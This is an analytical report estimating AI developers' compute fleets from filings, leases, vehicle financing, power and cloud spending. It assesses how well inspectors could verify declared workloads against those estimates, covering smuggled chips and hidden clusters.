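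Epoch AI assumes 1,700 watts per TPU, at which 1 gigawatt would run about 590,000 chips. If the $35 billion paid for that much equipment, each chip and its share of the system would cost about $59,000. The cost per chip is lower if the deal covers much more than 1 gigawatt. Anthropic had announced this expansion before Broadcom created the platform, so the $35 billion may pay for some of the $21 billion of TPUs that Anthropic had already ordered. Adding the two amounts could count the same chips twice.

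Cape Fear Advisors counts $29 billion of guarantees at Broadcom. That is about 83 percent of the platform's first transaction, and Anthropic is the platform's first customer, so the guarantees probably support lease payments on Anthropic's equipment. If that is right, Broadcom earns revenue when it sells the chips but may have to pay some of it back if Anthropic stops making lease payments.

On August 17, 2026, Nvidia agreed to a larger guarantee, covering leases at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building, with OpenAI as the tenant. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or missed a payment and did not make it up. The guarantee is limited to $105 billion, but it takes effect only as each lease begins, and it declines over 20 years.

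The limit is almost useless as a measure of capacity. It corresponds to about 2,800 megawatts if it equals 20 years of rent at $1.87 million per megawatt a year, but about 6,400 megawatts if it equals the cost of building the campus at Hyperion's cost per megawatt. Neither amount of capacity exists yet, and the power plants for the site still lack a funding agreement with the government.

Supplier guarantees also make revenue less useful for forecasting. The ECB objects that when a chip maker finances its customers, its reported demand depends partly on its own financing decisions. Past sales are still evidence of compute holdings, because someone received the chips. But a developer that could buy only with the seller's support may stop buying when that support ends, so an analyst should be cautious about projecting those sales forward.

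### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The best-known total for obligations under these arrangements comes from Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who put their "potential maximum nominal value" at more than $3 trillion for seven companies. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed expects the same companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction, which uses filings for dates near the end of June 2026, gives the amount of each type:

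| Type of obligation | Amount | Share | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | 4% | Alphabet, $51 billion |

The result, $3.18 trillion, is within about 4 percent of the total that Cape Fear Advisors reads from the Fed's chart. The Fed did not publish amounts for the three types, so the split among them may differ somewhat from the Fed's.

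Cape Fear Advisors objects that people quote a worst case as if it were a debt. The total does not discount payments due over decades, and it counts guarantees at their maximum, though most may never cost anything. For Hyperion, it can count both the rent and the guarantee on the same buildings. The rest consists of leases and orders, which are ordinary commitments for a fast-growing business. Adding Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came after the date of these figures, would raise the guarantees to $220 billion, still only about 7 percent of the total.

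The criticism applies more to the headlines than to the Fed, which gave the same warnings about discounting. Cape Fear Advisors accepts the Fed's main point, that in a downturn the largest technology companies could absorb losses their balance sheets do not show. Developers borrow against the leases and orders, so even an ordinary lease can support a vehicle's debt.

When a company rents from a vehicle, the rent goes in the first row of the table, so 4 percent is not the share of the total that involves vehicles. The first row includes Hyperion's $12.31 billion of rent and presumably rent that other companies have promised to vehicles they do not name. The published totals do not show how much of the $1.14 trillion is rent owed to vehicles.

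The total is even harder to convert into chips than the lease figures. Alphabet's $707 billion includes energy and content as well as computing equipment. Nvidia's $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments partly pays for making chips that other companies on the list have promised to buy. SpaceX is not one of the seven companies, so the total omits the largest chip lease. The ECB's estimate of more than $4 trillion in mid-2026 covers the same seven companies plus Anthropic, but it uses a different method, so the difference between the two totals does not measure Anthropic's commitments.

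### Do vehicles hide compute?

Many critics of these vehicles worry about hidden debt. Hidden computing power is a separate issue, and the vehicles could hide much of it only if several conditions held.

Special-purpose vehicles do not yet own a large share of the chips. SpaceX's lease and Broadcom's first transaction total $86 billion, and Valor's leases to xAI add close to $20 billion of rent, for a total of a little over $100 billion. Nvidia's data-center business takes in that much in a single quarter, and most of the equipment in the two larger deals has probably not arrived. The share could grow quickly if Broadcom's platform approaches 20 gigawatts.

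The chips would also have to be missing from the user's accounts:

| Arrangement | Does the user's capex include the chips? | Does the user's balance sheet include them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion (buildings only) | Probably, when Meta buys servers | Probably |
| xAI and Valor | Yes, if xAI bought the chips before selling them | Yes, because the sale failed |
| SpaceX and Apollo | Mostly no, unless capex includes finance leases | Probably, as a finance lease |
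| Broadcom's platform for Anthropic | Probably not | Depends on who holds the lease |
| Amazon's proposed vehicle | Yes, from the original purchase | Depends on whether the sale transfers control |

The table partly supports the claim. Capex becomes a worse guide to what a company uses, and an analyst who relied on it alone would miss most of SpaceX's new chips. But the balance sheet often includes chips that capex leaves out. It is least reliable when the company using the chips has a service contract or a lease short enough to count as an operating lease, because the company might then record only part of the chips' value, or none.

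A world total would miss chips held by special-purpose vehicles only if the sellers' accounts missed them too. Nvidia and Broadcom normally record the same revenue whether the buyer is SpaceX or a vehicle that rents to SpaceX, so the estimate of total chips sold stays about right.

The consolidation test applies to sellers as well as tenants. A chip maker that guaranteed a vehicle's leases and also controlled its main activities would have to consolidate it. Chip sales to the vehicle would then be transactions within one group, so they would not count as revenue. The chips would stay on the group's balance sheet, and the group would report rent instead. Nothing in Broadcom's or Nvidia's announced arrangements shows that this has happened, but it may become more likely as a supplier gives its customers more support.

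Special-purpose vehicles mostly cause errors in attributing chips to companies. Suppose the Apollo vehicle buys 700,000 GPUs for SpaceX in 2027. An analyst who divides Nvidia's revenue among known buyers may assign them to unnamed owners, who already hold about a quarter of all Nvidia computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. The world total would be correct, but 700,000 of SpaceX's GPUs would be counted under unnamed owners. The world total is little help to an inspector checking whether one developer has declared all its chips.

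The financing of large deals makes the chips hard to conceal. Apollo and Goldman Sachs had to persuade investors to buy $44 billion of notes, which meant telling them who would pay the rent. Each batch of SpaceX's equipment will have its own lease schedule and start date. An inspector with access to those schedules could trace the chips more easily than if SpaceX had bought them as part of its general capital spending.

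Small private deals are a greater concern. The 20,000 undeclared H100s in the opening example would cost about $700 million at $35,000 each, including servers and networking. A vehicle could borrow that amount from a single private lender and rent the chips to a private company, with no public bonds and no listed guarantor. The Fed finds that private loans make the debt behind AI harder to measure. The seller's revenue would include the sale, but $700 million is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its latest quarter.

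## Estimating the compute of developers that rent or publish little

OpenAI and Anthropic have rented nearly all the chips they use, so their own capital expenditure is almost useless for estimating how many they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). At $50,000 per GPU, that would buy fewer than 10,000, even if all of it went on chips. Its computing and infrastructure expense over the same six months was $8.9 billion, 18 times as much.

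Analysts therefore start from what a developer pays for cloud services, or from the electrical power of the data centers it uses.

### What the two companies have filed

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus confidentially on June 1, 2026, and announced the public version on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. By November 17, the planned offering was 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with the company selling about 801 million and existing stockholders selling the rest (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Auditors have examined Anthropic's accounts for 2023 to 2025 but not those for 2026.

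OpenAI has also submitted a draft, but confidentially (PitchBook, 2026). When Anthropic published its prospectus, Primack (2026) expected it to go public before OpenAI. Estimates for OpenAI still depend on figures it has chosen to release and on press reports of its finances, so they are harder to check than estimates for Anthropic.

### Two estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total power over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts and checks the results against OpenAI's reported cloud spending.

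| | Power model | Spending model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure for 2025 | 1.9 GW at the end of the year | $16.3 billion over the year |
| H100e, end of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| H100e, end of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

In the power model, Epoch AI first adjusts the 1,900 megawatts for rounding and other possible errors, which gives a median of 1,950 megawatts of IT power. It then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as the chips Nvidia sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier. Leaving aside older A100s, this gives about 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell. A Hopper needs 1,453 watts of IT power and a Blackwell 2,090, so this mix provides about 945 H100e per megawatt.

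At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would power 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's median is 6 percent lower, presumably because OpenAI still had some A100s, which do less computing per watt.

The estimate depends more on how power is defined than on the chip mix. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building loads, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI finds that surprisingly low and gives a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes those loads.

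### From a year's spending to a year-end fleet

The spending model uses this formula:

H100e at year-end = yearly spending rate at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The formula needs the spending rate at the end of December because the total for the year reflects the average fleet, which was much smaller than the year-end fleet. OpenAI's cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, so it was probably paying far more per month in December 2025 than in January.

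If spending grows at a steady exponential rate, an analyst can calculate the year-end rate from two annual totals:

year-end rate = year's total × G × ln G ÷ (G − 1)

Here G is the next year's total divided by this year's. For the end of 2024, G is 16.3 ÷ 6.8, or about 2.4, and the multiplier is 1.5. OpenAI's 2024 total of $6.8 billion therefore implies that it was spending at a rate of $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024. If growth continued at the same pace, the rate at the end of 2025 was about $24.5 billion a year. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that rate pays for 1.64 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's estimate. Using the $16.3 billion total at the same price would give 1.09 million, which is a third too low.

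Later figures can change an earlier estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than three times its 2025 spending. Using that growth for G raises the estimated spending rate at the end of 2025 to about $27 billion and the estimated number of chips by 11 percent.

Spending may also grow unevenly within a year. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If its spending had grown steadily, it would have been spending about $4.0 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI thinks more of the growth came late in 2025, so it uses about $3.6 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

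The two estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 agree within 6 percent, which is good evidence for both because one is based on power and the other on spending. The estimates for a year earlier are further apart. OpenAI's spending of $10.2 billion would match the power model's 384,000 H100e if it was paying about $3 an hour, the 2023 rate for an H100. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so it may still have been paying 2023 prices in late 2024. Epoch AI prefers the power model because it needs fewer assumptions.

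### Anthropic's conflicting figures

Spending and power capacity give different estimates of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion of cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's. But OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, roughly 75 percent of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI bases its estimate mainly on the memo. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, used around half of Anthropic's power, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, which provide about 977, used the rest. The average of 865 H100e per megawatt gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

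The memo comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI was presenting its computing capacity to investors as an advantage over Anthropic. If Anthropic's true capacity was higher than the memo's figure, the conflict with spending would be worse.

Epoch AI made its estimate in September 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus. The prospectus supports the $6.8 billion spending figure from press reports. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was 160 percent of its revenue in 2025. That is $7.2 billion on reported revenue of $4.5 billion, or 6 percent more than the press figure.

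Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, so that the annual total understates its December spending. We can test this with figures from the prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting that from the $8.9 billion for the half-year leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter. If Anthropic had been spending in December at 75 percent of OpenAI's rate, its first-quarter bill would have been at least $4.6 billion, so late growth can't explain the whole gap.

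Anthropic may also pay less than OpenAI per unit of computing. Its spending rate at the end of 2025 was probably about $11 billion a year, judging by the first-quarter bill and the growth since 2024. Spread over 1.19 million H100e, that is about $1.06 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.61 for OpenAI using the power model's 1.74 million. A discount of a third is large but believable for a fleet with so many custom chips, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPU costs its owner 44 percent less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed.

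The required discount would be smaller if Amazon started billing for new chips some weeks after they began running. The first-quarter bill would then better match the December fleet, and the price would be about $1.27, close to the $1.30 to $1.60 that Epoch AI derives from market surveys in August 2025.

The 1.4 gigawatts may also have included cooling and other building loads. If these added 30 percent to the IT power, Anthropic had about 1.08 gigawatts for computing, or 930,000 H100e.

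Amazon's data centers are a reason to doubt such a low figure. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had another 200,000. At Trainium2's efficiency, the two sites would use nearly 900 megawatts. That would leave only about 200 of the 1,080 megawatts for Anthropic's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, both of which it rents in large numbers.

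Differences in chip efficiency explain little of the gap. Trainium2 does less computing per watt, so 75 percent of OpenAI's power gives Anthropic about 68 percent of OpenAI's H100e, still far above 42 percent. Cheaper chips and a short billing delay could together account for most of the gap, so Epoch AI's figure of 1.19 million H100e is a reasonable central estimate. If Anthropic paid ordinary market prices, the true figure was probably between 800,000 and 1 million H100e.

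### When rental prices jump

A spending estimate is only as good as its price, and some 2026 contracts cost several times the 2025 rates. Google reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. A month has about 730 hours, so the price is

$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50 per GPU-hour

SemiAnalysis's August 2025 prices were $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $3.96 for the newer GB300. At those prices, an analyst who knew only the monthly payment would estimate between 318,000 and 382,000 GPUs, about three times the reported number.

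The contract may include services or equipment that the GPU count leaves out, which would inflate the apparent price per GPU. But Anthropic's accounts show that buyers in a hurry do pay more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic says in its prospectus that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

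That was about half of Anthropic's compute spending for the quarter, which *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts at nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Pricing the whole quarter's spending at $1.50 per H100e-hour would give an average fleet of about 3.0 million H100e.

A better method is to divide the spending on each type of contract by that contract's price and add the results. Google's reported price comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the GPUs are GB200s. If Anthropic paid that for the short-term half of its spending and $1.50 for the rest, its average fleet was about 2.0 million H100e. Dividing all of the spending by $1.50 would overstate the fleet by half. Anthropic doesn't publish the prices needed to check this estimate.

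A power figure avoids this problem because a price rise does not change how much electricity a chip uses. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026. At 865 H100e per megawatt, 5 gigawatts would run about 4.3 million H100e. An average of 2 to 3 million in the third quarter would fit a fleet growing to that size, though the 5 gigawatts may include capacity that is not yet running.

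### Anthropic's future leases and payments

Anthropic's prospectus also shows commitments far larger than its current spending. Leases that had not yet started grew from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion six months later. Fixed or minimum purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion.

Press reports soon gave different totals. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion in October, and Rijo gave $895.4 billion a week later. Global Data Center Hub explains that the totals cover different sets of contracts and that some of the filing's measures overlap. The table of commitments does not include estimated TPU purchases of $125 billion to $150 billion for 2028 to 2031.

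Payments due soon are more useful than total commitments for estimating computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes commitments of which about half will not come due until after 2030. The 12 months after September 2026 account for $70.7 billion, about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter. If all $70.7 billion went to renting chips, it would cover an average of 5.4 million H100e at $1.50 an hour each, or 1.8 million at $4.50.

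Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that the leases last five years and total $125.2 billion in rent, excluding interest. The first such data center opened in 2026.

After this change, Anthropic's cloud bills will cover less of its computing. If the chip leases are finance leases, Anthropic will report their cost as amortization and interest instead. An analyst will then have to estimate the leased chips separately and add them to the rented ones.

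### Models sold through partners' clouds

Estimates for both developers also depend on whether they include the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to host the developers' models. This choice can change Epoch AI's figures by 10 to 25 percent.

Epoch AI infers Anthropic's sales through cloud companies from what Anthropic pays those companies. Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on these sales, so they receive 20 to 40 percent of the revenue if the margin is 40 to 80 percent. They received $360 million in 2025, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue from running its models.

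Epoch AI estimates that the chips behind these sales through partners' clouds make up about 10 percent of Anthropic's total, because most of its computing went to research and training. The share may be smaller in 2026, since less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If partners' clouds still accounted for 20 to 25 percent of the compute for serving customers, they used at most about 8 percent of Anthropic's compute.

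Epoch AI includes these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but probably leaves them out for OpenAI. As a high estimate, Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models used a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The treatment affects any comparison of the two developers:

| Treatment of partners' clouds | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of OpenAI's figure |
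|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own accounting | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Left out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 62% |
| Included for both, high estimate for OpenAI | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% |

The same difference confused investors in October 2026. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, while a figure of roughly $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. The higher figure included an allowance investors had added for sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic counts as revenue and OpenAI does not.

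The allowance was about 40 percent of OpenAI's own revenue. If half of OpenAI's fleet serves customers, and hosted sales need as much compute per dollar as OpenAI's own, hosted sales would use about 20 percent as much compute as the whole fleet. That is consistent with Epoch AI's high estimate of 25 percent. But since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts, so there is now less reason to count the chips running those models as OpenAI's.

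### Laboratories inside larger companies

The AI laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceX raise a different problem, because their parent companies publish accounts for the whole group. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 depend on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
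| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centers |

For Meta's laboratory, Epoch AI starts with the 2.31 million H100e that Meta owned and assumes that 74 percent were running. It assigns 52 percent of those to the laboratory. Meta uses the rest mainly to select which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI then adds about 91,000 rented H100e to the laboratory's share.

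The 52 percent is a guess, and Epoch AI gives a range of 33 to 80 percent. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but this included spending on things other than AI. Meta's accounts can be used to set an upper limit on the laboratory's chips, but they do not show how Meta divides its chips among its activities.

The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is higher than the 550,000 H100e that Epoch AI gave for xAI's holdings in April, and closer to the 650,000 to 700,000 that SpaceX's purchases and asset note suggest.

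### What suppliers' filings reveal

A private developer's suppliers may have to publish information about it. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus disclosed its $1.25-billion-a-month contract with Anthropic five months before Anthropic's own prospectus became public. The contract covers the Colossus and Colossus II clusters and could bring SpaceX up to $45 billion by May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. An analyst forecasting Anthropic's computing power should therefore not treat the whole $45 billion as a firm commitment.

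The exit clause may also explain much of Anthropic's short-term spending. If Anthropic classifies this contract as short-term, three monthly payments totaling $3.75 billion could account for 75% of the third quarter's $5.0 billion.

The published terms include the sites, the price and the end date, but not the number of chips. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $15 billion a year would rent 1.14 million H100e, almost twice what Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. At the $4.50 implied by Google's contract, it would rent about 380,000 H100e. The lower number is much more plausible because SpaceX also needed chips for its own models.

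SpaceX's listing lets outsiders see the cost of its servers, its GPU depreciation and the terms of large leases. This is much better evidence about its chips than they had when xAI was a separate private company. But these figures describe what SpaceX owns or leases, and it now rents some of its computing power to competitors. If the 110,000 GPUs it rents to Google are GB200s, they provide about 280,000 H100e. Adding the 380,000 H100e it rents to Anthropic gives about 660,000, which is more than SpaceXAI's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Assigning all of SpaceX's chips to its own laboratory would therefore badly overestimate the laboratory's compute and miss a large part of Anthropic's.

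The prospectus also soon became outdated. By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini, compared with $45 billion in the prospectus.

Other suppliers' filings mostly describe capacity that does not exist yet. Nscale's registration statement, filed in September 2026, shows agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion, but only $2.6 billion of its $103.4 billion in contracts with all customers was active. SB Energy, which is building data centers for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, reported a backlog of about $439 billion but expected to earn only about $1 billion of it within two years.

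Cape Fear Advisors points out that the numerical tests for disclosing a customer or a transaction use one year's figures or a single transaction. Under the test that applies to CoreWeave's customers, for example, which is 10 percent of revenue, a developer could sign a 15-year contract and stay below the threshold until the capacity opened. Oracle's revenue was $67.4 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, so its threshold is about $6.7 billion a year, enough to rent about 510,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour each.

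## Testing declared AI workloads against estimated holdings

An estimate of a developer's computing power becomes a test when an inspector compares it with what the developer has declared. If a developer declared workloads that needed 1.2 million H100e and its accounts implied that it had 1.7 million, the inspector would ask what the other 500,000 were doing. The argument for checking declarations this way has four premises:

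1. Someone records every purchase of AI chips.
2. An analyst can convert the recorded dollars into a number of chips.
3. An analyst can assign the chips to the company that controls them.
4. An inspector can match the chips a company controls to the workloads it declares.

If all four premises were true, a developer could not run a large secret project without leaving some chips unexplained. The premise about workloads is by far the weakest, but smuggling casts doubt on even the premise about purchases.

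### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time. Nvidia or a server maker would normally have recorded a sale for each of these chips, but the buyer named in the records no longer has them.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists had detected roughly a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell and added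 an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer, which gave 700,000.

The two medians are fairly close, but this is weak evidence because both ranges are wide. The detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and that alone could change the total by a factor of eight.

Better records can reveal discrepancies in a company's holdings. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing import records with a physical count revealed the gap of about 50,000.

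Physical counts can also fail. US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already left.

Trade statistics offer another check, since the exporting and importing countries both record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $50,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 GPUs, though some of it may be ordinary servers.

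*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to work out how much of the world's capacity has no known owner. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to particular companies. (The paper calls these units chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e.) Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI does not model smuggled chips separately in that dataset, so the 660,000 H100e it estimates were smuggled are probably in this last group and would make up about a fifth of it.

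Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Sales records can set such a limit for the world, but a million is far too high to clear any single developer of hiding compute.

### Dollars, chips and control

Converting dollars into chips works best for a company that buys little besides chips. Epoch AI's range for CoreWeave's running fleet is only 3 percent either side of its estimate, whereas the high estimate from a single quarter of Meta's capex was 4.5 times the low one. Errors partly cancel over several years of purchases, so Epoch AI's range for the chips Meta owned at the end of 2025 is narrower, at 1.87 million to 2.84 million H100e. An inspector with the invoices could skip the conversion, because invoices normally list the number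 of units.

Cloud contracts and special-purpose vehicles make it harder to assign chips to whoever controls them. Analysts sometimes have to rely on what a filing leaves out. To estimate how much Meta was renting from CoreWeave in early 2026, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave's two largest customers, with 45 and 20 percent of its revenue, were Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer accounted for more than 10 percent, so on that assumption Meta was spending at most $800 million a year, enough to rent about 68,000 H100 equivalents at $1.34 an hour each.

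The inference is sensible, but CoreWeave does not name these customers. If Meta was the customer with 20 percent, it could have been renting about 136,000 H100e.

### Frontier AI and advertising at Google and Meta

An inspector who knew exactly how many chips a company was running would still have to find out what it was using them for. This is especially hard at Google and Meta, which use AI chips to select advertisements and recommend content as well as to develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Meta trains its recommendation systems on thousands of GPUs, and these systems use transformers, the same type of neural network as language models. Neither company's accounts report the two uses separately.

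Epoch AI's ranges for the two companies' laboratories at the end of 2025 are therefore wide, at 1.01 million to 2.55 million H100e for Google DeepMind and 0.61 million to 1.64 million H100e for Meta Superintelligence Labs.

For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the even split that Google has reported between its cloud business and its other uses. Some of the cloud half counts as DeepMind's, because cloud customers use its Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

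DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Only the even split comes from Google. Epoch AI chose the other two percentages partly by comparing Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also considered Alphabet's spending on shared research and a SemiAnalysis estimate that roughly 40 percent of Google's computing went to DeepMind's training. Its ranges are 20 to 61 percent for the cloud half and 40 to 81 percent for the other half.

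The evidence for Meta is thinner. In mid-2025, commentators on a podcast estimated that Meta used 50 to 60 percent of its GPUs for recommendations. SemiAnalysis attributes to Meta's laboratory about half of the computing power the company added that year. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at 33 to 80 percent, but calls this range "vibe-sy".

More accurate accounts would do little to narrow these estimates. The table shows what would happen if an inspector knew exactly how many chips each company was running but still had to guess the laboratory's share.

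| | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs, owned chips only |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's range | 1.01–2.55 million H100e | 0.53–1.52 million H100e |
| Range with an exact count of running chips | 1.09–2.29 million H100e | 0.57–1.38 million H100e |

Suppose Meta moved 100,000 H100e from advertising to training a forbidden model. That is as many chips as it had in the cluster it built in late 2024 to train frontier models. The laboratory's share of Meta's running chips would rise by only 6 percentage points, and Meta's purchases, depreciation and total chips would stay the same.

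### A hidden cluster of 32,000 H100s

Meta used about 32,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large language model. That is twice the number Epoch AI gives for Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. An undeclared cluster of 32,000 H100s would be small relative to any total an outsider could compare it with.

| Measure | The cluster | Total for comparison | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
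| Computing capacity | 32,000 H100e | OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100e | 1.8% |
| IT power | 46 MW | OpenAI's reported power, 1,900 MW | 2.4% |
| Purchase price | $1.1 billion | Meta's capex forecast for 2026, $135–145 billion | 0.8% |
| Depreciation over 5.5 years | $204 million a year | Meta's server depreciation, $17.5 billion a year | 1.2% |
| Rent for 90 days at $2 per GPU-hour | $138 million | OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025, $16.3 billion | 0.8% |

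Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI is 940,000 H100e wide, about 29 times the size of the cluster, so adding or removing the cluster would not visibly change the estimate.

The cluster could still break some of the proposed limits on training runs. At 30 percent of its peak speed, it would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a certain size. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The cluster would pass 10²⁴ in about 15 hours and 10²⁵ in six days, but would need 20 months to reach 10²⁷.

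Satellites might find a cluster that would not show up in the accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment. This cluster would need more than four times that much power. But a developer could put it in a declared data center, where one more hall of servers would attract little attention. If the developer concealed a separate site, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

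### The smallest omission that would stand out

An inspector could reasonably investigate any declaration that falls below the bottom of the 90 percent interval. The next table shows how much each company would have to leave out to trigger an investigation, assuming Epoch AI's central estimate is correct.

| Fleet at the end of 2025 | Central estimate | Bottom of the interval | Smallest omission that triggers an investigation |
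|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, running chips | 781,000 H100e | 758,000 | 23,000 (3%) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 | 64,000 (10%) |
| Meta, all owned chips | 2.31 million | 1.87 million | 440,000 (19%) |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million | 490,000 (28%) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 842,000 | 348,000 (29%) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million | 570,000 (36%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 | 390,000 (39%) |

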